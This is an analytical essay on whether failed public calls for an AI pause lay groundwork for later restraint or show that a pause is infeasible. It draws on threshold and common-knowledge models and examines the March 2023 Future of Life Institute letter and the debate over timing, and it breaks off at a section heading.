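# Do failed public calls to pause AI help later efforts, or show that a pause is out of reach?

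## What a failed call could change, and how to tell

An AI pause is a temporary halt to training or developing AI systems above some level of capability. Public calls for one became common after March 2023, when the signatories of an open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause training for at least six months on any system more powerful than the best then available. Over the next three years, scientists, campaigners and lawmakers made further requests, some for a halt and some for slower or more limited development. In 2026, staff and chief executives of AI companies joined them. Most of these people did not get what they asked for.

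People disagree about what these failed calls did, and the disagreement is mostly among those who would like restraint to happen. No laboratory paused because of the 2023 letter, but some campaigners date their movement from it. Others cite the same letter, with its famous names and worldwide press coverage, as evidence that no request of this kind can succeed. The groundwork view is that a failed call makes later restraint more likely. The infeasibility view is that failure shows restraint is unachievable, or makes it unachievable by persuading people that it is.

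A failed call is a public request for restraint that did not get what it asked for in the time it set, whatever else it achieved. People often argue about failed calls using evidence about pauses that took place. A pause could come too early, while the systems it stops are still harmless, and leave everyone less willing to stop again later. It could also come at a sensible moment but have bad rules that exempt some developers or leave nobody able to check the rest. In either case people would judge the policy by the burdens it put on them, whereas a refused call leaves no policy to judge. Lehman (2009), then president of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, gives Prohibition as an example of a policy whose movement was too weak to sustain it. That example is about a movement that won too soon, so it has little bearing on what happens to people whose call is refused.

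### How a refused request could prepare a later one

The Overton window is the range of policies that people can advocate in public without others dismissing them as extreme. Joseph Overton developed the idea at the Mackinac Center in the mid-1990s to explain what a think tank is for. Russell (2006), in the Center's earliest article on it for general readers, describes an upright yardstick with the most extreme policies on an issue at either end. A politician who wants to win re-election can support only the policies along part of it. Overton's usual example was schooling in Michigan. In the 1980s, a politician there could safely propose small changes to home-schooling rules, but not charter schools. Twenty years later, charter schools were well established and restricting home schooling had become the risky position, so both edges of the window had moved.

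The original account of the Overton window gives little support to the idea, often held by campaigners, that a bold demand makes a milder one look moderate. Russell describes Overton's method as research, teaching and patient argument. The window can also move away from a policy that was once acceptable. Lehman adds that politicians mostly react to the window instead of moving it, because policy change follows political change, which follows social change. On this account, a call that changes what voters think could matter even if every legislator rejects it, but one that only startles legislators probably would not matter.

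People also learn about one another from a public call. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) studied situations in which each person wants to act only if others do, such as a protest that is safe only when it is large. Each person must hear the message, know that the others heard it, know that the others know she heard it, and so on. This condition is called common knowledge. Chwe gives the example of two co-workers separated on a crowded bus. A friend on the street shouts to them both to come for a drink, and each would get off if the other did. One of them hears the shout and sees the other look up, but cannot tell whether she saw him. He stays on the bus, although both heard the invitation and wanted to accept it.

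Researchers who favour a pause but tell only close friends may not know who else agrees with them. Once they sign a list that newspapers print, each can see the other names and knows that the others can see hers. They keep that knowledge even if every laboratory ignores them. But the refusal is public too, so everyone also learns that everyone else saw the call fail, which counts against the view that failed calls lay the groundwork for later efforts.

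The effect of a little reassurance depends on how willingness to act varies across a group. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gave each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose thresholds are x or lower, and r(t) the share acting at time t. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops where F(r) = r. In Granovetter's example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, only one person riots.

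The same arithmetic applies to signatures. Suppose ten prominent researchers would each sign a call for a pause once enough of the others had signed.

| Situation | Thresholds of the ten | Average | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First call | 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Second call, after one researcher's threshold falls from 4 to 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Second call, after one researcher's threshold rises from 1 to 2 | 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.7 | 1 |

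On the first call, three of the ten people sign and the process stalls, since everyone left needs at least four companions. If the three keep their jobs and reputations, a colleague may decide that three companions are enough, and the rest then join the second call one after another. If journalists ridicule the three, one of them may want more company next time, and only one person signs the second call. An observer who counted signatures would report a consensus in one case and a lone eccentric in the other, though the two groups are almost identical. The seven who didn't sign the first call were therefore not necessarily opposed to it. Granovetter likewise warned that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

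The model gives the groundwork view only limited support. It takes people's thresholds as given, so it cannot show whether a failed call lowers or raises them. The dramatic result also requires thresholds that are close together. If there were a wide gap after the third signature, reassuring one person would change nothing. AI companies may be even harder to move. Some restraint takes the form of a conditional pause, a promise or rule to halt only if a stated danger sign appears or if others halt too. If every developer would stop only after all its rivals had, none would have a threshold of zero, so none would stop first, however much each wanted a general halt.

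Low visible support for a cause can mislead even its supporters about how much support it has. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) models how a person choosing what to say in public weighs the rewards and punishments for each position against the discomfort of misrepresenting a private belief. In the model, people who dislike a government keep quiet while the opposition looks weak, which keeps it looking weak. A small rise in the opposition's apparent size can then lead many of them to join it openly at once. Kuran's most detailed case is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. In spring 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, still told associates privately that the Shah would survive it. Kuran picked revolutions that took the world by surprise, so the cases illustrate how hidden support can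 surface but don't indicate how often it exists.

International relations scholars describe a similar pattern among states, which they call the life cycle of a norm, or shared standard of proper behaviour. Norm entrepreneurs, the people who first press for the standard, persuade a few governments. Once a critical mass has accepted it, rarely less than a third of all states, others follow quickly to keep their standing, and eventually hardly anyone debates it. Suffragists' calls failed for most of the eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, and only twenty states had adopted women's suffrage by 1930. Some forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years, many without any domestic campaign.

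However, many norms never reach the tipping point, and scholars cannot predict which ones will. Some states' support also matters more than others'. Britain and France produced land mines, so their decision in 1997 to support a ban helped it more than the support of a country that had none. By the same reasoning, an agreement to restrain AI would need the countries where the leading developers work, however many others signed.

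The most practical argument for the groundwork view comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how the US federal government took up new ideas before 1984. In his theory, as set out in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2018), problems, proposals and political moods develop separately, and major change becomes possible when they come together during a short policy window. Officials quickly shift their attention between issues, but a workable proposal may need years or decades of revision before enough people find it acceptable. Advocates therefore prepare one and wait, because once a window opens, Kingdon writes, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". The economist Milton Friedman, whom Russell quotes, saw his own work similarly, as keeping alternatives "alive and available" until they became politically possible.

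A refused proposal could be one of those alternatives. Its chances of being used may be poor, since Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) observe that most windows close before anyone can exploit them. But preparation seems to matter. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reports Thomas Birkland's finding that a crisis does not open a window by itself, and that its effect depends partly on whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. Party numbers and vetoes can still stop a proposal that reaches the agenda. On AI in particular, Signé cites a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention on social media influenced the agenda of the US Congress when people discussed AI's economic effects, but not when they discussed its ethics. Campaigners who want a pause for safety reasons may therefore get less attention from policymakers than the general theory suggests.

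The content of the proposal also matters. Cairney describes British politicians who enthusiastically took up "prevention", the idea of helping people before their problems grew costly, but had very little sense of what to do. A failed call that leaves behind draft rules and people who understand them is more useful when a political opportunity arises than one that leaves only a slogan.

### Why a refusal might make the next attempt harder

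A proposal may lose value while its advocates wait, although Kingdon's patient advocates assume it will not. Before anyone asks for a pause, its supporters can only guess who would resist and how hard. They learn some of this from a public refusal, and what they learn is usually discouraging.

Opponents also learn from a failed call. They find out what the other side wants, who its allies are and which arguments worked, and a lobby formed to defeat one proposal is already in place to oppose the next. Signé summarises work by Khanal and colleagues on large technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs". These companies draw attention to some problems and away from others, present their own platforms as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. If preparing before a policy window opens favours whoever is better organised, it may well favour these companies.

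People who warn of a harm also risk being accused of crying wolf and losing credibility when it does not appear by the time listeners expected. At a New York Times event in late 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose remarked that people were starting to discount AI safety advocates' predictions because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. Strictly, the charge applies only to warnings that give a date, and the 2023 letter did not forecast when a catastrophe would come. Asking for precaution against an uncertain harm is also different from predicting it. But listeners do not always make these distinctions, and they may hear a call to stop now as a claim that the danger is immediate.

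Demands tied to a computing-power threshold become outdated especially fast. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, proposed strict duties for developers of models trained with as few as 10^23 computing operations, including a commitment to halt work on any model they could not show to be trustworthy. Meta had openly released a model above that threshold the same summer. Each harmless model that passes such a threshold makes whoever proposed it a little less credible. A real accident would presumably make those who warned early look prescient.

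Advocates also worry about political capital, the limited goodwill and attention they can draw on when they ask people in power for something. Leahy and Gabe, who want to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can), report that many people in AI safety, business and politics tell them a halt would be good but is infeasible. These people reason that anyone who asks for a halt will lose influence over modest measures that are feasible, so it is better to ask for those. Leahy and Gabe answer that people who feel constrained by the Overton window, the range of ideas considered acceptable in public debate, are themselves part of what sets it. They argue that these people's silence lets everyone else describe a halt as a fringe idea and makes speaking up harder for those who do.

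One commenter on the essay pointed out that a person can want a minimum wage of $20 and campaign honestly for $15. Another asked whether the silent people really wanted a halt or simply disagreed. The second objection is more damaging, because candour can only reveal agreement that exists, and Kuran's mechanism also depends on that agreement. The fear that advocates lose influence by asking for too much is evidently common, but neither Leahy and Gabe nor the people they argue with measure how much influence is lost, so we don't know how accurate the fear is.

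Finally, the belief that a pause is impossible can be self-fulfilling. Kuran's *Now out of Never*, published in 1991 after the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, describes how people who hid their dislike of their governments gave those governments "an aura of invincibility". The last row of the table of signatures shows the same effect on a small scale. One researcher expects nobody to follow and holds back, others hold back in turn, and the poor result confirms the first researcher's opinion. So the strongest form of the infeasibility view and the groundwork view both depend on how a failed call changes people's beliefs about each other. They differ over whether it makes people expect more or less support from others.

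### How much one failure should count

How much we learn from a failed call depends on how likely it was to succeed. A calculation with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, shows this. The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose an observer thinks at the outset that the probability that restraint is achievable, p, is 0.3. If it is not achievable, a first call always fails. If it is achievable, a first call still fails with probability f, because people need time to hear the argument and organise. After a failure the observer's estimate should be

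pf / (pf + 1 − p).

With f at 0.9 this comes to 0.27 / 0.97, or about 0.28. The observer expected the call to fail either way, so they have learned almost nothing. With f at 0.5 it comes to 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.18, which is a serious drop. Three failures in a row widen the difference, to about 0.24 and 0.05, provided the calls were independent. Three versions of the same request to the same executives are hardly independent, so the second and third refusals should count for less.

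Much of the disagreement over failed calls is about f. After a defeat, the organisers have a reason to say nobody expected to win, and their critics have a reason to say conditions will never be so good again. Forecasts made before the result are therefore better evidence than either side's recollections.

The formula also treats the achievability of a pause as a fixed fact that a call can reveal but not change, whereas the groundwork view holds that a call can change it. With f at 0.9, the failure lowers the estimate by about two percentage points, so if making the call raised the real chance of later success by three points, an observer should be slightly more hopeful after the refusal than before the attempt. With f at 0.5, the call would have to raise that chance by more than twelve points to have the same effect.

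### Reading a real case

We can't observe what would have happened without the call, so we have to infer its effect from the evidence it left. Five questions are useful for this, though the answer to each can mislead in a different way.

- Did the organisers and signatories stay together? Birkland's finding about crises gives a reason to care, since groups have to exist before they can be ready. Continued staff, money and joint work are good evidence. A long list of names is weaker, because a signature costs most people very little.
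- Did anyone reuse the demand or its wording? Kingdon's theory predicts reuse, usually after revision, and revision is hard to interpret. Many people who called for restraint in 2026 spoke of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI improves without necessarily stopping it. That could be the older demand in a more acceptable form, or a sign that its supporters gave up on it.
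- Did later actors credit the earlier call? A legislator who names it as a source provides fairly direct evidence, and an organiser who claims the credit provides much less. Silence proves little, since politicians seldom advertise a debt to an unpopular campaign.
- Did beliefs about feasibility change? Polls, forecasts and private statements from before and after the call would be best. Excuses are informative too. When the United States felt obliged to explain why it still needed land mines in Korea, the explanation was itself evidence that a norm against them had formed.
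- Could an incident or a technical advance explain the later support instead? AI systems have improved enormously since 2023, and many people may have grown worried by using them or reading about them, with no help from any letter.

The last question is the hardest, because the answer can be "partly". An accident may lead people to demand action, while an earlier campaign determines which action they demand. The order of events helps to separate the accident's influence from the campaign's. If support jumps in the weeks after an incident, among people with no connection to the earlier call and for measures it never mentioned, the call probably deserves little credit. If legislators respond to the same incident by taking up a draft that the losing side wrote two years before, the call deserves a good deal of credit, although the draft might have remained unused without the incident.

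All of this looks tidier in hindsight than it was. Kuran remarks that once a revolution has exposed hidden conflicts, a writer with a little imagination can explain it with almost any social theory. Once a movement has succeeded, it is similarly easy to describe every early defeat as a step toward success, whether or not it helped.

The choice of cases also distorts the evidence, because researchers are more likely to come across failed calls that led to something. Their organisers give interviews, and their successors mention them in speeches, while a call that led to nothing may survive only as a dead web page. Suppose four of twenty failed calls prepared the ground for a later success. If historians remember all four of those but only two of the other sixteen, then two-thirds of the known cases support the groundwork view, when the true rate is one in five.

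## The six-month pause letter of March 2023

The best-known call for an AI pause came eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model the public could use. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange such a pause quickly. The institute is a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology. Its founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who is its president, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

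The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The rules were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research. They were not asking anyone to stop AI research in general or to withdraw existing products.

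OpenAI had recently written that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and might need to limit how fast they increased computing power. The signatories answered, "That point is now." Tallinn said the laboratories often spoke sensibly about caution and coordination but never said when they would act, and the letter was meant to press them on that.

Over 1,100 people had signed the letter by the time Fortune (2023) reported it on 29 March. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* also lists Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. No chief executive of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic signed.

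The count then rose quickly, but sources differ on the total. Two MIT students who studied the signatories that spring reported over 50,000 signatures within two months, but the institute reported more than 30,000 in September, and its page showed 31,810 in August 2026. The larger figure may include unchecked signatures. Someone had shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and pranksters added people who had not agreed to sign. On either figure, nearly everyone who signed did so in the first six months.

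None of the leading developers agreed to the pause. Mollman (2023) reported on 31 March that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to one when asked on the *Hard Fork* podcast. In May, Google announced that it was training a new model, Gemini. Musk launched an AI company, X.AI, within months of signing the letter. In September, the Future of Life Institute wrote in *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* that no pause had happened and that the race between companies had probably intensified.

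OpenAI's conduct is harder to classify. At a Senate hearing on 16 May, Senator Josh Hawley asked witnesses about the proposed moratorium, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. He had said something similar in April. A reader commenting on *AI #8*, an issue of Zvi's weekly AI newsletter, thought safety was unlikely to be the motive and noted that Altman had also predicted the end of ever-larger models. Whatever the motive, an unverified statement about one company's schedule fell short of the joint, public halt the signatories had asked for.

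### What the organisers expected

When the six months were up, Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that the letter's key goal was to legitimise a worry that many people already had but were afraid to voice, in case others took them for "Luddite scaremongers". He said he had never expected an immediate pause, and that the public response had overwhelmed him. In another interview that month, which AIPressRoom reposted as *Six months on from the “pause” letter*, he described the aim as moving the Overton window.

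There is evidence from before the deadline that the organisers wanted the letter to turn private alarm about the AI race into common knowledge. The timing matters because people whose demand has just failed have a reason to remember a different one. In Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution*, a podcast episode released on 13 April 2023, Tallinn said that people at the institute had discussed on 21 March how many others were privately alarmed, including some inside the laboratories. They thought a letter could make this alarm common knowledge. A commenter who had seen the letter being organised gave the same reason under an early review of it.

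The organisers also seem to have hoped for an actual pause. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), first published on 31 March, that its "central hope" was for the competing companies to pause and coordinate. According to Madhav's summary, *The case for halting AI development*, Tegmark argued in a podcast from about the time of the letter that a coordinated global pause was the only chance to make the necessary changes, and that enough public pressure could slow the race. This is consistent with his statement in September that he never expected a pause, since he could have thought one necessary without expecting it. But he made that statement after the call had failed, whereas the aim of making the worry respectable dates from before the failure.

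Tallinn was more hopeful in April than Tegmark later recalled being. He said the letter might still bring about a pause, with "double digit" uncertainty in both directions, which implies a chance of at least 10 per cent. He added that he wanted to avoid a self-fulfilling prophecy, so he may have sounded more confident than he was. Most others who made predictions at the time expected the letter to fail. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) reported that the technology world was talking about the letter that week, but that few people expected a slowdown soon. Musk said in June that he "didn’t think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had signed to put his opinion on record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*).

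Judging by these forecasts, most people who signed or commented had little reason to change their minds after the refusal. The observer in the earlier illustration initially thinks restraint is achievable with probability 0.3. If that observer gave the letter a 1 per cent chance of producing a pause, its failure should lower the estimate to 0.29 / 0.99, or about 0.29. If the observer gave it 10 per cent, the least that Tallinn's phrase allows, the estimate should fall to 0.20 / 0.90, or about 0.22.

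However, Tallinn had argued for six months partly because a refusal would then be informative. The drafters added and removed the figure several times. They finally kept it because they thought a successful six-month pause would give people confidence that pausing was possible, while a failed request for six months would be more useful than a failed request for an indefinite halt. If companies refused an indefinite halt, people could always say they would have accepted six months. The refusal in 2023 removed that excuse, so on Tallinn's own reasoning it is some evidence that a pause is out of reach. It is evidence about voluntary pauses in particular, because no government tried the moratorium that the letter proposed as a fallback.

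The companies' situation also limits what we can infer about their preferences from their refusal. The Future of Life Institute believed that laboratories would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and the explanation in an interview reposted by AIPressRoom was likewise that executives could not pause alone. In such a group, nobody has a threshold of zero, meaning that nobody will stop before someone else does. The letter was therefore addressed to all developers at once, but it gave none of them assurance that the others would stop.

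### Why people signed

The best evidence about the signatories comes from Struckman and Kupiec's *Why They're Worried* (2023), a paper for an MIT course. In spring 2023, before the six months were up, they sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early ones with MIT affiliations. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. The people they reached were on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

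Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought a pause was the wrong step. The technology executive Alessandro Perilli doubted that any signatory expected a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but valued a public statement by technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. A large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears and worried more about misinformation, fraud, job losses and the concentration of power. But all agreed that development was moving too fast.

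Struckman and Kupiec sort the reasons for signing by audience, but do not count how many people gave each one. Some signatories hoped to give developers an excuse to be careful. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought companies probably had slowed a little, though he admitted nobody could know. Others wanted to reach regulators. The roboticist Alan Winfield said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Many wanted the public to pay attention. Joe Kwon said he would be happy with that result even if the moratorium failed.

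The sample is small, and people who answer a student's email about a letter may be more reflective or ambivalent than those who do not. Even so, the finding complicates the argument from common knowledge. Someone reading the list would naturally suppose that thousands of experts wanted a six-month halt and feared losing control of AI, but the wish most of the interviewed signatories shared was for more caution. If the rest were like them, the letter publicised broad unease more accurately than support for a pause, and a later organiser who counted the names as votes for a halt would find less support than expected.

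It also means many signatories lost very little from the refusal, since they had signed to draw attention and they got it. Tallinn said so many people signed in the first few days that the institute had technical problems.

### The objections in 2023

Many critics thought the request was too vague to carry out. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Axios that the letter contained "no literal proposals" and that its signatories had already been working on the problem for a decade. Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office, doubted that there was "a single plug" to pull. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

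The institute replied that the amount of computation used in training was a reasonable measure of a system's power, so the limit could be a computing threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On the FLI Open Letter* that at most four organisations could have trained anything above GPT-4 in the next six months. They could simply have agreed not to, with no new law and no agency to enforce it. That answers the charge that a short pause was unworkable, but not the question of how anyone would have checked compliance.

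The signatories also did not say clearly what would end the pause. They wanted powerful systems developed only once people were confident that the effects would be positive, and Zvi, who supported the letter, thought this came close to a permanent ban. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked why the pause should last six months instead of six weeks or six years. When the host of the Cognitive Revolution podcast asked Tallinn what would make him comfortable with training the next model, Tallinn mentioned better tests and research into how models work, but named no condition that would be enough. The institute published its policy recommendations on 12 April, three weeks after the date on the letter. Kingdon's theory holds that advocates need a worked-out proposal ready when an opportunity comes, and by that standard the most detailed part of the plan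 came late, after attention had peaked.

Some critics thought a pause would be unfair or dangerous because the leading developers would lose their advantage. A cap at the level of GPT-4 would hold OpenAI back while its rivals worked to catch up, and Chinese laboratories might not stop at all. The institute answered that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Zvi also doubted that a pause would reduce OpenAI's lead much, since companies could keep collecting data and improving their existing models, then train a better successor when the pause ended. This is a good reply to the worry about competition, but it also makes the pause itself less valuable. Zvi accepted that, and supported the letter mainly because a first act of coordination would make later ones easier.

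Researchers who studied the harms of existing systems objected to the letter's choice of risks. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said the signatories had invoked speculative dangers and ignored versions of the same problems that were already hurting people. He called containment "a remedy that's worse than the disease". The linguist Emily Bender attacked the institute's interest in the far future. Others said that talk of uncontrollable minds was advertising for AI companies. The institute replied that it cared about present harms too, that the two concerns were compatible, and that progress toward human-level AI was real even if some scientists doubted it.

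The drafters had tried to include both groups by listing propaganda and job losses alongside loss of control. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews suggest that this won over some people with near-term worries. It did not win over the most prominent critics, and Zvi, whose concern was extinction, thought the list confused two problems with different solutions. Later organisers face a difficult choice, because the broader list of dangers brought in more names but made the demand harder to defend.

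Some people who wanted restraint also objected to the letter. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI, feared that raising the alarm this early would make later alarms less credible. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, declined to sign because of related concerns about timing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned of AI catastrophe for two decades, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short, though he was glad that others were signing.

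### Did public opinion change?

Tegmark told Albergotti that opinion polls had "really changed after the letter", and cited a recent one in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. A poll taken after the letter can show support, but it can't show a change unless the same question was also asked before the letter.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the most careful survey from the period, which covered nationally representative samples of American adults in three waves. It has no earlier data on views about slowing AI.

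| Dates | Sample | Bearing on the letter |
|---|---|---|
| November to December 2021 | 1,232 | Before the letter, with no questions on slowing AI |
| April to May 2023 | 1,169 | Repeated the 2021 questions just after the letter |
| May to July 2023 | 1,099 | Added questions on slowing and regulating AI |

In the third wave, 71.3 per cent supported public campaigns to slow AI development and 71.0 per cent supported government regulation that slows it. These are large majorities, but people tend to agree with survey statements, and support might have been lower if the questions had asked people to weigh a slowdown against its drawbacks. The researchers added these items because of the political debates of early 2023, which is a small sign that the letter influenced what pollsters asked. It also means there is no figure from before March for comparison.

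Between the two main waves, in late 2021 and spring 2023, people became more opposed to building AI with a mind of its own, and by 2023, 69 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI. In the same period, a Google engineer claimed in June 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. With only one reading before all these events and one after them, nobody can say how much of the change was due to the letter. A ban on sentient AI is also a different policy from a pause. Isolating the letter's effect would have required asking an identical question in early March and again in April. Even then, GPT-4 came out so close to the letter that their effects would be hard to separate.

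The polls weaken the argument that a pause is infeasible because the public would not accept a slowdown. But they do not show how many Americans would base their vote on the issue or make sacrifices for it, and legislators respond more readily to opinions held that strongly.

### What followed in 2023

On 30 May, ten weeks after the letter, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) listed leading figures who had signed it but not the March letter, among them Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Musk and Wozniak had not signed the statement, nor had anyone at Meta.

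This looks like the sequence that the groundwork view predicts, with a few people speaking first and more cautious colleagues joining the second time. But the second text did not mention a pause, and a chief executive could sign it and still approve new training runs. The March letter may have made it easier for executives to talk about catastrophe in public. It is at least as likely that they signed in May because the new statement committed them to nothing. Hinton had held back from criticising any company while he worked at Google, which he left in April.

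The organisers' own demand changed too. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (21 September 2023), the Future of Life Institute asked governments to register large concentrations of computing power, audit AI systems and license only those that developers could prove safe. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said leaders needed the legal and technical ability to halt development when it became dangerous. Tegmark compared this to drug regulation, under which a company waits until it has shown that its product is safe, and expected such rules to cause pauses as a side effect. After the refusal, the institute therefore still saw a halt as one possible result of regulation, but no longer relied on companies to volunteer.

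The institute also credited the letter with starting a worldwide conversation, and listed later developments, including a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and meetings at the White House. Several signatories were equally pleased, but the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had also signed, complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and pointed out that no new laws had passed. Tegmark himself told TIME that month that regulation had moved even more slowly than he would have predicted five years before.

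Larger government responses came that autumn. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies training models above a very high computing threshold to notify the government and share safety test results. On 1 and 2 November, the British government hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that recognised the possibility of catastrophic harm. The order's reporting rule resembled the tracking that the March signatories had wanted, but neither the order nor the declaration called for a pause or mentioned the letter. The rule, a more modest measure than a pause, lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

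Direct acknowledgements of the letter are scarce and mostly come from its organisers. The clearest outside example they could point to was UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, which cited the letter within days when urging governments to adopt its ethical principles for AI, but those principles predated the letter. Hawley's question at the May hearing is further evidence that the demand for a pause reached lawmakers, though it led to no moratorium. When Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke of extinction from AI in her annual address that September, she was using the language of the May statement, since the word "extinction" does not appear in the March letter.

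ChatGPT and GPT-4 explain much of the rest. Millions of people, including legislators and their staff, had tried ChatGPT before the letter appeared, and the European Union had been drafting its AI law since 2021. Even in Tallinn's account, alarmed newspaper columns about the race came first and helped persuade the institute that the moment was right. Governments would very probably have held hearings and meetings in 2023 without the letter. It is less clear that senators would have asked about a moratorium, or that reporters would have asked Google's chief executive to stop training models. The letter therefore most plausibly affected which questions people asked about AI that spring. There is much less reason to think that it affected what governments then did.

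The letter's organisers kept their audience and their access to politicians. On 24 October 2023, Tegmark submitted the *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023) to a forum on AI convened by the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer. The institute's newsletter had more than 25,000 subscribers when Akhil (2023) announced the letter to them in *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, and more than 40,000 six months later, though fast-growing general interest in AI probably accounts for some of the increase. By 2026 it had more than 70,000 subscribers, and the institute had published further open letters, including a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

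## The argument over asking now or waiting

Many of the people who worry most about AI expect the world to need a pause one day but think it is too soon to ask for one. Others with the same worries think that anyone who waits for the right moment will miss it. The best time to start asking may come years before the best time to stop training AI systems, but both groups tend to argue as if the two dates were the same. A good argument about when to pause doesn't necessarily show when to campaign for it.

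### The case for waiting

Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, declined to sign the 2023 letter and explained why in a 2024 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. His argument about when to pause has three premises.

1. Extra time is worth most when AI is powerful and improving fast, especially once AI systems can automate the research that improves them. At that stage, having six months for safety work instead of two could make an enormous difference.
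2. Companies and governments have a limited willingness to pause, and an early pause, especially a voluntary one, may use it up.
3. Clear evidence of spectacular capabilities will make people much readier to act than they are now.
4. So it is better to save a pause for later.

Shulman offered the second premise only as a possibility and gave no example. He also thought an early pause could do harm. If only the more worried companies stopped, the least worried would gain influence. If only the United States stopped, its lead over other countries would shrink. Whoever was ahead at the critical moment would then have less time to be careful. He said he might think differently about a binding agreement that all the great powers supported.

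Shulman also argued that even if an early pause did some good, he would put it "quite far down the list" of requests to policymakers, because it would use a lot of political capital for the benefit it brings. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, restated the idea as choosing the bundle of policies that, at any given level of public concern, adds the most safety while annoying unconcerned people the least, and a six-month halt annoys them a great deal. Shulman preferred safety research and government supervision of the companies. He also liked President Biden's order that developers report on their most powerful models, since it gave officials a chance to step in later and barely slowed progress.

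In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander calls a late pause a "surgical pause" and asks which six months people should choose if they can have only six. The researcher Tom Davidson has usually thought of advocates as having "limited chips to spend on pausing". He suggests that, for several problems people hope to solve during a pause, pausing once AI can help with the work could plausibly be ten times as useful as pausing now. He thinks a pause just after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful.

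Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, had a different reason for hesitating. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the whole world would pause work on more capable general AI, on the chips used to train it and on the algorithms behind it. But he feared that a campaign for such a pause would produce only a partial one. A government might ban large training runs, for example, while companies went on buying chips and improving their methods. If the ban then lapsed because people felt its supporters had "cried wolf", AI could advance much faster than if nobody had paused. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

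Karnofsky's view of a partial pause depended on its details. He thought a moratorium that Congress passed with broad public support would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first, and that an executive order the next president was likely to cancel would be bad. He had little confidence in either judgement. He worked on getting companies to promise to halt under stated conditions, because he expected far more people to agree to that than to an immediate stop. But he also thought at least someone should campaign for a pause now, because the attempt would show how readily the public responds. A failed campaign would show this too.

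### The case for asking now

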